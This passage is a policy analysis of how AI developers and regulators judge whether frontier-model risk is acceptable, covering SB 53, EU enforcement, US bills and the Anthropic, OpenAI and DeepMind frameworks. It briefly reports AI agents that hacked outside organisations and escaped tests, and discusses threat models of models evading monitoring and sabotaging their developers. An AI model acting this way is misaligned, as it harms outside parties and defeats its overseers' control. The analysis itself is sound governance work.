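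The law requires the developer to comply with its own framework. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one violates the statute and carries civil penalties. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A cautious company has a reason to write a vague framework, since a precise limit creates a precise legal duty. The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

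### How OpenAI answers both

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it must have under the EU code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice. The new document uses California's figures but mentions more than 50 "fatalities", where the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI gives this as an example of severe harm, so the wording doesn't necessarily exclude injuries.

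OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the code's four compulsory risks, and that its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. It says it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". This nearly merges the estimate with the criterion, because a model's tier indicates how large the risk is and also helps determine whether that risk is acceptable.

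The tiers describe abilities, with three for each risk:

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without humans |
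| Loss of control | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out evasion |

None of the tiers contains a probability or a number of deaths. The document gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires them. The full framework sent to the AI Office may have some.

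OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce it enough, but it doesn't define those levels in numbers or in words. It describes its safety margin more concretely. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This guards against tests that miss a capability, but OpenAI still doesn't say how much risk it would accept once a model is over the threshold and the safeguards are in place.

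OpenAI makes the judgment internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company "may" ask outside experts for their views. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on who approves a deployment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In principle this gives a public body a say in the judgment, because the AI Office could find a company's criteria or reasons inadequate. But the office has few people to do this, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement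 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These issues mostly concern risk analysis and safeguards. Virkkunen's list doesn't include acceptance criteria, though it may not be complete.

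*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes. A case about agents that escaped from tests might be decided on that question, without settling whether a provider's idea of acceptable risk was good enough.

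### Bills that would let government decide

Three proposals in the US Congress, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would go further than either regime, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would shift the judgment furthest toward the government, because advanced models would need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also give officials their own evidence for the estimate by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

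The government could take over the decision about whether a model's risk is acceptable without stating a criterion for it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might learn the limit only when the government blocks its model.

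## How do AI developers get from a risk estimate to a decision?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide internally whether a model's risk is acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. None of these criteria includes a maximum level of risk. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

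| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it estimate? | Residual risk, for each threat and overall | The model's capability level, then residual risk | Whether the model has reached a critical capability level, then residual risk |
| What is the criterion? | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risks are down to "manageable levels" |
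| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |

### From a promised limit to a risk-benefit test

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risk within a limit. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy used capability thresholds as a proxy for the acceptable level. For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

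Anthropic had weighed risks against benefits when it wrote those standards. Since version 3.0, it has weighed them after estimating the risk, in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it analyses the "absolute" risk that remains after safeguards. It then explains, in a separate "risk-benefit determination", whether and why the benefits justify the risks.

The policy now separates the estimate from the judgment more clearly than version 2.2 did, so a reader can accept the estimate and still reject the judgment. But its risk-benefit test is looser than a fixed limit because it allows more risk as a product's expected benefits grow. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people, and the policy doesn't explain how to weigh one group's benefit against another's risk.

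Anthropic's experts draft each report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Because a report covers models that are already in use, the risk-benefit determination that justifies a release can come after it. But the officer must approve relevant deployments, and Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

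### The collective-action argument

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If one paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

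Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. It makes no equivalent promise for when a rival is close behind and careless, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

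In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it wants everyone to be required to do, and doubts that the policy will make this happen. In November, the day before Anthropic's stock-market launch, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the company's risk-taking. The centre's newsletter reports more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The organisers cite Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

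The collective-action argument is a serious reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic no longer states a limit. Rivals' actions affect how a company should respond to a risk that is too high, but the company can still say beforehand what level would be too high, and admit it if it exceeds that level and goes ahead anyway. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, but it hasn't defined "significant".

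### What does "low" mean?

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, rates four risks:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| People use AI to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
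| People use AI to make new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

Anthropic (2026) writes on its policy updates page that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the ratings are words such as "very low", "low" and "medium", and the summary that presents them doesn't define them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi reviewed the August report and judged that it doesn't strictly define these terms either, which makes its conclusion partly a matter of impression.

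ISO 31000 allows ratings in words, so a risk estimate doesn't have to be a number. An organisation can define "low" as a range of probabilities for a given harm, or describe the circumstances that would count as low. If it does neither, "low" serves as both an estimate and a verdict, because in ordinary English it suggests both that a risk is small and that people can live with it. Thezvi would rate the misalignment risk "medium", but no evidence could settle that disagreement until both sides defined their terms.

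Anthropic estimates the risk from new types of biological weapon numerically. According to thezvi, it gives each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop one, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the top of each range gives 1 in 500 per decade for each attacker, so Anthropic's high-end total of 1 in 50 would correspond to about ten attackers. Thezvi disputes the estimate, saying some of these figures are far too low. Thezvi also argues that even 2% a decade would make this "a super important risk", an objection that a better estimate would not resolve.

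### Two revisions in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". It divides most of this risk by kind of misalignment, such as known and unknown. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic mostly describes these terms in words such as "unlikely" and gives an argument for each.

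The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company raised the rating because it had become less certain. With the report, it published a review by an instance of its own model, Claude, which disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the change.

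A risk rating can rise even if the argument behind it hasn't changed. Suppose a developer argues that a risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The expected risk is then about 6 in 100,000, nearly six times the original figure. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as expected harm, so its estimate should include doubts about its own reasoning. But it could also have left the estimate unchanged and raised the rating as a precaution, in which case the increase would be a safety margin. The published explanation is consistent with both possibilities, so a decision maker can't tell whether the rating already includes a margin.

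The other revision is easier to classify. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its answers. The Next Web reports that this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had another model search every message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

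Anthropic corrected its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" because the February analysis had assumed safeguards that were partly missing. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this gap itself raised real-world risk, but sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The estimate changed without anyone reconsidering how much risk was tolerable.

The August rating for automated research was "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. These ratings were higher than in February, but Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. That may be right, since the benefits may have grown too. But neither readers nor employees can tell from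 such a test how high the ratings would have to be for the work to fail it.

Anthropic also changed a criterion between the two reports. Its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and ISO 31000 encourages such revisions. But the change matters to the result, because the August finding sounds close to the old threshold.

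### Sixteen employees

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and stated: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

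This criticism concerns the estimate. METR's verdict on the argument doesn't mean that the risk was high, since a very low rating could be correct even if the evidence for it was poor. Anthropic's researchers are also unusually well placed to know whether a model could do their jobs. But they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and surveying 60 of them instead of 16 would not remove that conflict of interest. Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

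METR also reviewed the August section on misalignment, on narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments and changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

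The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but did not for the August report. Even a full review focuses on whether the information and reasoning are adequate. The reviewer may dispute any key claim, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

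### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework first classifies a model by its capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to such harm. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

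The only acceptance criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk, and the framework doesn't specify how small the residual risk must be. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, assesses the residual risk, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

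One group can reasonably both estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable, because people who understand the safeguards can help decide whether to rely on them. But "sufficiently minimized" blurs the conceptual distinction between these tasks, which the US National Research Council wanted agencies to keep. If the group reported the residual risk first and its recommendation separately, the chief executive could accept the estimate and still decide that the risk was too high.

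Capability levels can affect a decision without any estimate of harm. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level, and reviews it before releasing the model. For advanced AI research capabilities, these reviews also cover large-scale internal use. The 2025 version describes an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable, so the company treats risk evaluation as a separate step. But "manageable" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimized", and the company's own governance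 bodies decide whether a safety case is good enough.

### A baseline that moves

Companies may also judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes relative to a baseline such as a world with competitors' models. The result depends heavily on that baseline. Suppose attackers using existing models carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each developer may release a model that adds no more than five. The first release raises the total to 105. The next developer measures from 105 and raises it to 110. After ten such releases the total is 150, although every developer has stayed within the limit. If they had all measured from the original 100, only the first release would have been within the limit.

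Some capability thresholds have fixed baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline can move with other companies' models later, when the company decides what to do about a dangerous capability. OpenAI's advisory group may consider the risk from those models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

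Anthropic has a similar procedure. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Under both companies' rules, outsiders should at least learn when a company is using the marginal risk argument, but neither set of rules limits how far the total risk can rise.

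The case for a moving baseline is that one developer's restraint may not lower the total risk. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers whom one company turns away can use the rival's model. Withholding the safer model would then lose its benefits without preventing an attack.

That reasoning works best for misuse, where someone denied one model can use another, and is much weaker for misalignment. If a company's AI sabotages its safety research, a rival's carelessness does not make that harm less likely. When two companies run the same risk, a catastrophe is nearly twice as likely as when only one does.

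A company also influences the baseline. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the August report that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, partly because others train models on Claude's outputs and partly because its success attracts investment. A developer that speeds up its rivals could later cite their progress as a reason why its own restraint would achieve little.

### Adding the risks together

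Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an assessment of each threat and of overall risk, but provides no method for combining the individual assessments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly judge each category of risk separately. In February, Anthropic found that each of its four risks was low and then concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test. But several low risks can add up to a high one, just as ten systems that each stay within a limit can together exceed it.

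Adding the risks together can also mislead, because some of them affect others. In its February report, Anthropic treats sabotage as dangerous largely because it could raise the chance of other catastrophes, for example by half. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from automated research is 2%, and there is a 10% chance that sabotage raises it by half. Sabotage then adds 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of a catastrophe from automated research rises to 20%, the same sabotage adds a full percentage point, even though the model is no more likely to attempt it. A team that rates sabotage without knowing the latest estimate for automated research could be wrong by a factor of ten.

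Verbal ratings are hard to combine even within a single category. One heading in the August report reads "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", and this risk is one part of the misalignment total. Thezvi argues that the total must therefore be at least "low". If "very low" and "low" are separate ranges, the objection is correct, and Anthropic's arguments could not have supported "very low" for the total. If the words are used more loosely, Anthropic's statement may be defensible, but nobody can work out the total from the ratings of its parts.
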